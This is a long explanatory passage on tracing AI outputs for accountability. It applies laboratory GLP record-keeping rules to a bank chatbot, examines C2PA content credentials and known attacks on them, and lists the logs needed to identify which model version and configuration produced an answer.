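Every study has a study director, whom the Code of Federal Regulations calls "the single point of study control". This scientist is responsible for the conduct of the study and for interpreting, documenting and reporting its results. The director signs the final report and must ensure that all raw data are archived. No. 17 also requires the director to check, before a study starts, that the laboratory has validated the computerised systems the study will use.

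A quality assurance unit monitors the study on behalf of the laboratory's management. For each study, the unit must be entirely separate from the people who direct and conduct it. The unit inspects work in progress, checks the final report against the raw data, and signs a statement listing its inspections. The statement goes into the report, so a regulator can see when the inspections took place.

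Part 58 requires the laboratory to name one archivist to look after the material once the study is over, and to admit only authorised staff to the archive. If the laboratory goes out of business, its records pass to the company that commissioned the study. The required retention periods are fairly short. Records of a study that supports a marketing application can sometimes be discarded two years after approval. A mortgage may run for 25 years, so a bank adopting GLP's rules would need to choose its own retention period.

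The fourth reader is the government inspector, who may examine the facility and copy its records. If a laboratory refuses, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. However, inspectors have no general right to see the quality assurance unit's findings or the corrective actions it recommended. The likely purpose is to let the unit write frankly to management, since people tend to soften criticisms they expect an inspector to read. As a result, the regulator may not see the laboratory's most informative document.

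The FDA can disqualify a laboratory if it broke the rules, this damaged the validity of its studies, and milder measures have failed or probably would fail. The agency may then presume that any study from the laboratory is unacceptable, including studies from before the disqualification. A company that relies on such a study may have to show that the problem did not affect it. This reverses the usual burden of proof and gives companies a reason to care about the record-keeping of laboratories they hire.

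These arrangements meet Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires someone who must explain, a forum that can ask questions, and consequences. The mortgage bank has many people involved in BankGPT but no equivalent of the study director. Naming one would not settle who was to blame for the bad advice, but it would at least give the regulator one person who had to know what was running.

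### When nobody reads them

An audit trail can be switched on and still fail to expose altered data if no one reviews it. A well-known example comes from drug manufacturing, which follows a separate set of rules called Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) but uses much of the same laboratory equipment. In 2005 Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled all its products. US inspectors found that staff had turned failing test results into passing ones, and that the company's quality unit had not been reviewing the audit trails in which the laboratory's data system had recorded evidence of this.

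Other companies had the problem too. MHRA and its foreign counterparts found fundamental failures during inspections, and many of those failures led to regulatory action. MHRA responded with its *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018), which covers laboratories, clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution.

Reading every entry is not realistic either, and No. 22 does not require it. Laboratories can limit the review to activities that matter for GLP and can use exception reports, which are validated searches for events defined in advance as unusual. These events could include deleted results or a sample that an analyst processed four times. The bank could similarly flag template edits outside working hours or releases without a matching approval. Such searches are the only practical way to supervise millions of log entries, but they find only the kinds of misconduct their designers had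 in mind, so it makes sense for a person to also read a random sample of the log from beginning to end.

### How much of this fits an AI system

Banks don't have to follow GLP for their chatbots, but the comparison is useful because GLP was meant to solve the same problem of reconstructing a result that somebody may have had reason to misrepresent.

The rules about people apply to AI systems almost unchanged. When the engineer replaced template 14 with template 15, paragraph 80 would have required the bank to keep both versions and record the time and the engineer's name. Paragraphs 81 and 98 would have barred both the engineer and the product owner from turning off the record of template edits or holding administrator rights over it. This is difficult in a small company, where the person who writes the prompts may also be the only one who knows how to run the server. One solution would be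 to have an outside administrator manage the records.

Section 58.130(e) is harder to apply because it requires the record to identify the individual responsible for data input, and nobody at the bank entered the assistant's answer. The customer typed the question but cannot reasonably be held responsible for the advice. The sensible adaptation is to name the person responsible for each part of the configuration, as the bank's PROV graph does.

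The rule on repeated processing applies well here. A loan officer who asks BankGPT for an affordability summary and presses "regenerate" until a more favourable one appears is doing what the analyst does with the baseline. If the bank keeps only the last of five versions, a reviewer sees a reasonable summary but not that the other four advised against the loan. The same problem arises when an engineering team repeats a safety test until the assistant passes and keeps only the final result.

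How well the bank can meet paragraph 86 depends largely on who runs the model. The bank can record its own templates, documents and thresholds, but if an outside provider hosts the model, the provider may be the only one who knows which version produced an answer. OECD No. 17 already covers hosted services and treats their providers like any other supplier. The laboratory needs a written agreement that sets out each side's responsibilities, and its management remains responsible for judging the risks to the data. The supplier does not have to follow GLP itself, but it must work to a documented quality system that the laboratory has found acceptable. Inspectors may ask the supplier for documents or inspect its infrastructure.

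On these terms, if a provider did not disclose its model versions, the bank would have to negotiate for the information or choose another supplier. This rule is clear, and it is fair because the bank chose to use the service, but it assumes that the customer has some bargaining power. That may be true of a large bank, but it is probably not true of a small lender buying the same service on standard terms.

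Paragraph 88 raises a similar problem. A virus-protection update rarely affects study data such as a rat's weight, but replacing an AI model changes the component that writes the advice. If the provider gives no notice, the bank cannot decide what to retest. Change control is a sound principle for AI, but the contract must require the provider to announce changes before they take effect.

Incident tracing under paragraph 99 may be the most valuable rule to borrow, but it would take more work at the bank than in a laboratory. If a balance reads two grams high, the laboratory can correct every weight. A trace from a faulty model version, like the forward query from the eligibility page, also includes customers who received good advice, so someone has to read the conversations.

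### Can anyone validate a system that varies?

All of GLP's computer rules depend on validation, which means showing that a system is fit for its intended purpose throughout its life. Before a laboratory uses a system, it writes down what the system must do, sets acceptance criteria, tests the system against them and keeps the evidence. With few exceptions, No. 17 does not allow laboratories to validate a system after they have started using it.

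This works well for a spreadsheet that calculates average organ weights, because the right answer is known, the same inputs always give the same output, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover most of what might go wrong. It is harder for BankGPT. Two competent advisers may disagree about the right reply to a customer, the assistant may pass a test one day and fail the identical test the next, and a few dozen tests would cover less of what might go wrong.

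GLP can still apply to a system whose outputs vary, since laboratory instruments vary too. A balance gives slightly different readings for the same weight, so laboratories set tolerances and regularly check that readings stay within them. For automated equipment, No. 17 recommends statistical tools such as control charts. A bank could similarly specify an acceptable rate of unsuitable advice instead of expecting none.

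Suppose the bank puts 300 realistic questions to the assistant and finds no unsuitable recommendation. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 300 good answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the bank can be 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 1%. With 100,000 conversations a month, up to 1,000 customers could still get bad advice each month. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, the bank would need about 3,000 questions without a failure.

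The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble what customers really ask and that the system is still the one the bank tested. If the provider changes the model a week later, the 3,000 good answers are evidence only about the old version. A balance's errors are also usually small and familiar, while a language model can be wrong in ways that nobody thought to test for. So statistical validation is possible for AI, but it provides weaker assurance than laboratories are used to, and each change to the system invalidates it.

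### The European proposal to freeze the model

European regulators have proposed stricter rules for medicine factories. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a draft AI annex to the EU's GMP rules, and on a revised Annex 11, which covers computerised systems. Annex 22 was still under discussion in mid-2026, when the European Medicines Agency held a workshop on it. It would not bind a GLP laboratory because it applies to manufacturing, but it directly attempts to fit AI into the same tradition of validated systems.

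The draft focuses on critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it allows only models that are static, meaning they do not learn while in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. It explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. Factories could still use them for less important work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

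A camera system that checks glass vials for cracks could qualify, and it would avoid most of the difficulties with BankGPT. Its makers would train the model, freeze it and test it on images not used in training. Because the model would not change afterwards, the test results would still apply to the system in use. If a cracked vial later reached a patient, an investigator could run the stored image through the same model and expect the same result.

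There are good objections to the proposal. Determinism does not make a model accurate, and a frozen model that misses a certain kind of crack will miss it every time. Conditions can also change after the model is frozen. If the factory switches to a glass supplier whose vials reflect light differently, the old test results become a poor guide, which is why the draft also calls for monitoring of performance and inputs. A ban on whole classes of model also doesn't account for how people use them. A language model whose every output is rigorously checked might be safer than a deterministic one that nobody supervises.

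The division between critical and other uses is also harder to maintain in practice than to define. A model that drafts reports on production faults might count as non-critical because a qualified employee approves each report. If that employee has to approve sixty reports in a morning and signs them unread, the model is effectively making the decision, and the signature wrongly attributes it to the employee. An audit trail that recorded how long each report was open before approval would help expose this.

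Still, the draft suggests a useful way to divide up a system like BankGPT. The bank could calculate affordability with a fixed formula or a frozen scoring model, and use the language model only to explain the result to the customer. It could validate the formula or scoring model by conventional methods and rerun it exactly. The language model might still explain the score badly, but an investigator could determine whether the score itself was right without asking the assistant the same question 3,000 times.

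## What do content credentials record, and what do they leave out?

A content credential is a provenance record stored inside a media file. Media and technology companies developed it because pictures and videos often reach people who could never ask for the records an organisation keeps to itself, such as workflow records and laboratory audit trails.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for content credentials. It drew on two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The coalition has more than 500 members, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). Camera makers use the standard to show that a photograph came from a camera, and AI companies use it to label what their generators produce.

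### How a manifest works

The technical name for one such record is a manifest. Suppose the mortgage bank's marketing department needs a picture for an advertisement, and a designer types a description into an image generator that follows the standard. The generator then does five things:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the picture, for example that the generator created it at 10:00 on 2 March.
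2. It computes a hash of the picture and stores this as a further assertion, the *hard binding*. The hash skips the part of the file that will hold the manifest.
3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a *claim*.
4. It signs the claim with a private key.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds that in the file.

To check the picture, a program first tests the signature against the signer's certificate, an electronic document in which a recognised authority vouches for the signer's key. It then compares the assertions with the hashes in the claim, and the picture with the hard binding. If somebody repainted the sky or changed the creation date after the picture was signed, one of the hashes will not match.

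Later the designer opens the picture in an editing program and adds a banner. If the program supports the standard, it writes a second manifest with a new hash and signature, and keeps the first manifest in the file. The second manifest refers to the earlier picture as an *ingredient*. C2PA's developer guidance distinguishes three kinds of ingredient. A *parentOf* ingredient is the earlier version of the same picture, a *componentOf* ingredient is something the designer added to it, such as a logo, and an *inputTo* ingredient is an input to an AI model, such as a prompt. An investigator can follow these links from the finished advertisement back to the first version, as in a PROV graph.

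### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the investigator knows that the holder of a particular key signed these assertions, and that nobody has since changed the parts of the file that the hashes cover. The key often belongs to a software company. For example, OpenAI issued the credentials for a video from its Sora generator, and those credentials did not identify the person who requested the video.

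As with any digital signature, the signed statements may still be false. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report for C2PA co-founder Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues conclude that how much people should trust the content depends on how much they trust the signer. A signature also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026).

C2PA's own guidance describes how someone could exploit this. A citizen journalist films civil unrest and signs the video. Years later, an attacker replaces the manifest with his own and presents the film as footage of a recent event. His signature is valid because he did sign the file. A news producer can expose him only by finding the original manifest, with its earlier date, in a separate archive.

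### The fields for AI

C2PA set out how to describe AI-made files in a white paper of July 2026, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026). The main field is *digitalSourceType*, which takes its values from a vocabulary that the news industry's standards body, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), maintains. Four of them matter here:

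- *trainedAlgorithmicMedia*: a model made the whole file.
- *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia*: a model altered or enhanced existing material.
- *compositeSynthetic*: the file combines several elements, and AI generated at least one.
- *humanEdits*: a person made the change.

The field applies to a single action, so the record for one file can list an AI creation followed by a human edit. The software can also record where in the file the action took place, as a rectangle in a picture, a span of seconds in a recording, or certain paragraphs of a PDF. In one of C2PA's examples, the record shows that AI replaced a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video.

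A newer assertion, *ai-disclosure*, describes the model. Developers don't have to include it, and if they do, the only mandatory field is *modelType*, which can contain as little as the word "diffusion", the name of a common technique for generating images. The model's name, its identifier and the level of human oversight are optional. The code that Google publishes for the standard lists three values for oversight: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated.

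The white paper uses *inputTo* ingredients to record what it calls the generation recipe. Each input gets its own entry: the prompt, a reference image, and settings such as the number of steps and the seed, a number that fixes the generator's random choices. An *inputTo* ingredient can also point to a hash of the training data. C2PA treats these inputs as context, not as parts of the result.

### One advertisement, four questions

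The bank's finished advertisement shows a family outside a house, under a banner that reads "Fixed at 2.9% for ten years". The bank has never offered that rate, and a customer complains. Suppose both programs filled in every optional field.

The first manifest then records that version 3.5 of the generator created the whole picture at 10:00 on 2 March. It names the model, identifies it by a web address, describes the work as prompt-guided, and includes the prompt, seed and settings. The second manifest records that a person opened the picture in an editing program and edited it at 15:20, inside a rectangle that matches the banner.

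| Incident question | What the manifests answer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A generator made the picture, and a person added the banner that afternoon | When the bank published the advertisement, and who saw it |
| What was running? | Both programs and their versions, the model's name, the prompt, the seed and the settings | The exact weights, the generator's system prompt and its filters |
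| Who had changed or approved it? | Which companies' keys signed the manifests | The designer's name, and whether anyone approved the rate |
| What would have happened otherwise? | The inputs for another attempt at the picture | Whether the provider still runs that model |

The entry for the banner is the most useful because it shows that the false rate is in the part a person added, so the bank can stop examining the generator and ask its own staff about the banner instead. A workflow record or an audit trail could provide the same fact, but a regulator or journalist could read the content credentials from a downloaded copy without the bank's help.

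### What an investigator would still lack

Few real manifests are likely to be this full. The minimum for a new AI image is a time, the name of the software and a *digitalSourceType*. With only those, an investigator would learn which product made the picture but not which model version. The optional model identifier may not settle this either, because in C2PA's examples it is a web address, and a provider could change the model at that address. C2PA presents *ai-disclosure* as going well beyond a simple "AI-generated" label, but it does so only if developers choose to fill it in.

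A manifest has no dedicated field for approvals or overrides. The label "human-validated" does not identify who validated the content, what they checked or whether they had the authority to approve it. If a manager rejected the 2.9% banner and a colleague published it anyway, the manifest would look the same as if the manager had approved it. The bank could define a custom assertion for approvals, which the standard permits, but other organisations' software would not be able to interpret it.

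Privacy is a good reason to leave out the prompt, which may contain a customer's name or a confidential plan. C2PA warns developers about this and advises them to get the prompt author's consent. The standard also allows later *redaction*, in which software removes an assertion and notes the removal in a new manifest. C2PA suggests that companies keep a detailed manifest internally and publish a redacted one. This is a sensible compromise, but it lets the company decide which outsiders may see the full version.

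Content credentials work poorly for chat text. C2PA lists plain text among the formats that cannot hold an embedded manifest, so the manifest must be stored separately, and a customer who copies BankGPT's answer into an email does not copy the manifest with it. Young and colleagues report that signed metadata works for text only inside structured files such as Office documents and PDFs. If BankGPT's advice were sent as a PDF letter, a manifest could mark the paragraphs that the model wrote.

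Content credentials are even less suited to actions that produce no file, because every standard manifest must contain exactly one hard binding to a piece of content. When BankGPT decides not to refer a customer to a loan officer, that decision produces no content to bind a manifest to.

### When the signature itself goes wrong

In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains the method. Horshack used a camera without the signing feature to convert the picture into Nikon's own file format. He then exploited a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode of a Z6 III with the feature to produce an exact digital copy of the picture with a valid signature. Nikon suspended its certificate service, which stopped only new users from installing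 certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

Months after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues checked one of Horshack's signed AI images (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). Adobe's checking tool reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because an online check can compromise users' privacy.

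Golaszewski and colleagues carried out a security analysis of the whole standard and found other problems that would matter in an investigation:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Checking tools then display the new date without a warning.
- The standard lets software exclude parts of a file from the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the location, so that owners can remove it, and the researchers inserted a false location that a checking tool then displayed.
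- Certificates expire. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They describe the underlying cryptography as well tested and blame the way C2PA combines it, so better rules could fix much of the problem. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 in April addressed none of their remaining concerns. Young and colleagues note that version 2.3 also improved certificates by making them reflect how secure the signing device is, but they still think an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance without a protected area in its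 hardware.

Some of these weaknesses matter less to an organisation that keeps its own records. If the bank checked the advertisement's manifests on the day of publication, and stored the file and the result in a tamper-evident log, a certificate that expired a year later would do little harm. An outsider who has only a copy from social media is in a worse position.

### Whether credentials survive an upload

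Social media platforms usually compress or resize uploads, which often removes the manifest. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had content credentials, and posted it to eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave notice that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to find it.

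Larger tests have counted how often platforms label AI content, which doesn't show whether platforms keep the manifest. A platform can read a manifest, add a label and then discard the manifest. Viewers would still see the label, but an investigator would lose the recorded time, software version and prompt.

In 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, made 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

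Many of these failures came from mismatched formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that Meta's generator put its AI label in ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn did not read. Google and OpenAI put theirs in C2PA manifests, which Instagram apparently did not read. Pinterest read both formats but recognised only OpenAI's manifests, not Google's, because Google used a more complex version of the C2PA standard.

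The most recent test also examined what remained in the files. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten AI tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable AI signal. In September 2026 the researchers uploaded them from empty accounts and looked for labels after 24 hours:

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled |
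|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 |
| X | 17 | 7 |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 36 |

The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals. The surviving signals were ones that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect. TikTok consistently added credentials recording its own AI label, but these do not restore the lost history.

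The percentages for each platform are rough because they come from 17 files and a single prompt. Instagram's result looks far better than it did in Indicator's March test, but the two tests used different tools and different mixtures of images and video, so some of the apparent improvement may come from those differences.

People can also remove a manifest on purpose. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could deter this only by treating a missing manifest as suspicious, which would require nearly all genuine content to have one. Today that rule would cast doubt on almost every old photograph and on pictures from most people's phones, so a missing manifest is not evidence that content is either genuine or fake.

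### Finding a lost manifest again

C2PA's answer to stripping is to keep a second copy of the manifest in an online repository and link the picture itself to that copy. An invisible watermark, a pattern of small pixel changes that software can detect but people normally can't see, can provide the link. It encodes an identifier, which a checking program extracts and looks up in the repository. Adobe has released a watermarking program for this purpose, TrustMark. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* says that TrustMark's watermarks can survive processing by platforms.

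Software computes a fingerprint from the picture's appearance without changing the picture. A resized copy gives nearly the same fingerprint as the original, whereas an ordinary hash would change completely. The checking program then searches the repository for similar fingerprints.

Similarity searches produce more false matches as the repository grows. If two unrelated pictures have a chance *q* of matching falsely and the repository holds *N* manifests, a search will return about *qN* wrong ones. If *q* is one in a million and *N* is ten million, each search returns about ten wrong manifests. C2PA therefore recommends that a person compare the pictures before relying on the result. Young and colleagues rule out fingerprints for high-confidence results but consider them useful to forensic investigators, who have time to examine each match.

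Watermarks avoid this problem because the identifier should lead to a single manifest. Young and colleagues consider combining a watermark with a securely signed manifest the most promising approach. But a detector can miss a damaged watermark, and an attacker can copy a watermark from one picture to another, which would attach the wrong history. To catch such copying, C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with the picture. If a detector is public, attackers can also keep altering a picture until the detector no longer responds. When Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies in August 2026, it found them for six and fooled all but one.

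Attackers may also want to make a genuine picture look fake. Someone could use an AI tool to change a few unimportant pixels in a real photograph of police violence so that platforms label it as AI-modified. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the picture was edited, which would expose this trick if the manifest survived.

Text is harder to watermark than pictures. Paraphrasing can remove the mark, and detection becomes less reliable as the text gets shorter, so a watermark in a two-sentence reply from BankGPT would be hard to detect. For any format, recovering the manifest also requires that someone stored it and still runs the repository.

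### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity are exempt from the deployers' duty, and Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this exemption could cover many of those who post deepfakes.

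The Act does not prescribe a technology. For technical guidance, companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by experts and published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed by the end of July (European Commission, 2026).

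Providers that sign the code promise to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They also promise to offer the public a free means of detection, and to make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027. IPTC (2026) observes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name it.

That metadata must record only whether AI generated or manipulated the file, with a signature and, where possible, a time. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) lists the details that the code encourages but does not require: the AI system, the provider and the type of operation. The code also asks companies to leave out information that is sensitive for privacy or business reasons, and a prompt could easily be sensitive for either reason. A company can therefore comply fully with the code without giving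 an investigator the model version or the prompt.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026. It applies to generative systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers must include a machine-readable "latent" disclosure and offer users a visible one, which the law confusingly calls a "manifest" disclosure. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) also requires providers to offer a free tool that reports whether their system made or altered a file and displays any provenance data it finds about the system.

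California is also placing duties on platforms, where many manifests now disappear. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. The bill also requires cameras and other recording devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to offer a latent disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act only lists labelling among the measures that the largest online platforms could take against systemic risks.

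The Californian law covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not apply to BankGPT's written answers. The European marking duty covers text, but the bank's compliance team would learn from a mark only that an AI system wrote the answer, which they already know. A provider's log of its outputs could help them more by connecting the answer to a particular request. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code describes logging as better suited to text than fingerprinting, but only as a supplement to the other markings. IPTC lists logging as optional.

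## Which records identify the model and configuration that produced an output?

A provider's log can connect BankGPT's answer to a particular request, but the compliance team still has to find out which weights produced the answer. The log probably contains a model name, but how precisely that name identifies the weights depends on how the provider uses it.

### Why a model name is not enough

A dated OpenAI model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one *snapshot*, the company's word for a fixed version of a model. An undated name is often an *alias*, which OpenAI can redirect to a newer snapshot. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI updated the snapshot behind the alias chat-latest on 6 August 2026. A bank using that alias would find the same name in its logs for 5 and 7 August, even though different snapshots produced the outputs. The *Backward compatibility* section of OpenAI's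 documentation warns that the same prompt may work differently in two snapshots of GPT-4o, and recommends pinned versions, which stay fixed.

A model name that looks specific can also come to refer to a different model. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek would answer every request for its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash from noon Beijing time on 14 September 2026. Customers would pay less, and DeepSeek said Flash did better in the company's own tests. But a company that had validated a product on V4 Pro would get a different model without changing its code.

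Some services choose a model separately for each request. When a filter for sensitive content stops a request to Anthropic's Fable 5, the company passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, according to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The response includes the name of the model that ran. A bank that logs only the model it requested would therefore have the wrong model on record for these requests.

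Two models with the same name may also have different weights. To save memory and money, a host can *quantise* a model, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers. 商傳媒 reports that OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, allows quantised copies unless the customer opts out. A developer who fine-tunes a model often stores the result as an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that the software combines with the original model. If BankGPT uses an adapter, the bank has to identify both the adapter and the base model, since replacing either changes the assistant.

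Some model names refer to more than the model's weights. In November 2026 OpenAI released gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, which pairs a general model with a *harness* (the software around a model) designed for clinical questions. If the answers got worse, no one could tell from the name alone whether the model or the harness had changed.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A hash of the weight files would remove most of the ambiguity about which model produced an output, since every fine-tuned or quantised copy has its own hash. But saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash, so different hashes do not prove that two models behave differently.

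If the developer also signs the hashes, the model is a *signed model*, and anyone who downloads the files can check their origin. An *AI bill of materials* lists a system's parts. For BankGPT, these would be the base model, the adapter, the fine-tuning data, the retrieval software's embedding model and the software libraries, preferably with a version, supplier and hash for each. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for AI models.

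These tools are most useful to an organisation that runs its own model. An inventory only describes what somebody installed, so the bank would still need a log entry linking each answer to the hash of the model that produced it. If a provider hosts the model, the bank cannot compute a hash because it never receives the weight files.

### What providers show their customers

Customers of hosted models get weaker identifiers. OpenAI gives each request an ID and advises customers to log it so that its support team can find the request later. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, documents a field called *system_fingerprint* for monitoring changes in the back end, the provider's side of the service. If the fingerprint changed on the day before the bad advice, the bank would know that the back end had changed, but not how.

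Some providers also return *log probabilities*, which express how much probability the model assigned to each candidate for the next *token* (a word or part of a word) and are useful for checking a model's identity. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI returned them for the top 20 candidates and Google's Vertex AI for the top five, while Anthropic returned none.

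All of these identifiers depend on the provider's honesty and competence. 商傳媒 reports that industry and legal experts are calling for a stronger arrangement, in which the hardware signs a statement attached to each response. The statement would contain the model's identifier, a hash of its weights, its numerical precision and a hash of the system prompt.

The technology for this is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that can certify which software and data it contains. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in one, the model produced about 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% less with a single request. That is a small slowdown for most services. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and someone would have to publish the correct hashes for comparison. Getting providers to agree to offer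 it would probably be harder.

### The configuration fields

A perfect identifier for the weights would still leave the rest of the configuration unknown. For each answer, the bank should be able to retrieve the following:

| What to save | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | Did the provider pass the request to another model? |
| Adapter and numerical precision | Were these the weights that the bank tested? |
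| Full assembled input | What text reached the model after the software had combined the template, conversation and passages? |
| System prompt, including any text the provider adds | Which standing instructions applied? |
| Retrieved text as it then stood | Did the wrong income limit come from the catalogue or from the model? |
| Tool definitions | Which tools could the model call, and how did the software describe them to it? |
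| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | How much variation did the settings allow, and how much could the model reason before answering? |
| Filters, with their versions and results | Did a filter remove or rewrite anything? |
| Serving software and hardware | Did the problem affect only some servers? |

If the bank could keep only one of these, it should keep the full assembled input. Software often shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit, so an investigator who has only the template and the customer's messages might not realise that the model never received the customer's stated income. The bank should still save the parts separately, because the combined text may not show which catalogue page a passage came from.

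An empty field can also mislead, because the host applies its own default when the bank's software does not set a value such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that hosts choose temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. The bank should therefore set every value it can, and record each value and who changed it.

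Small changes to these settings caused weeks of trouble for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in spring 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March to make the assistant faster, then shipped a faulty change to how it cached data on 26 March. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the code worse. It reversed that change four days later. Anthropic explained that the three changes had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

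Anthropic's own tests missed all three problems. Its staff were using different builds of the software, the caching fault appeared only in old sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop from the prompt changes, according to InfoQ (2026). The company has promised to keep better track of system-prompt versions. Stella Laurenzo, a user who had kept her own records, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. However, she could not see Anthropic's configuration, and the company's account did not confirm all of her claims.

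### Same weights, same prompt, different behaviour

An earlier case at Anthropic involved faults in the servers themselves. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Models affected | When | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent requests to servers set up for a different context length | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% at the peak on 31 August |
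| A misconfiguration corrupted the choice of tokens | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September (to 28 August for Opus) | Not published |
| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus | Not published |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the 16% figure is for the worst hour. But about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were likely to go to the same server. The rate also depended on where customers bought the service. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% through Google's. The model name alone would not show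 which cloud handled a request, so the bank should also log which company's service it called.

The compiler fault shows most clearly how behaviour can change while the weights and the prompt stay the same. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random from the most likely. A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, had caused parts of this calculation to use different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic had been working around the resulting errors since December 2024. Removing the workaround in August exposed a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

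The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran nearby, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. If this had happened to BankGPT, an investigator with the right weight hash and the exact prompt could have run that prompt on the matching model, found nothing wrong and mistakenly cleared the system.

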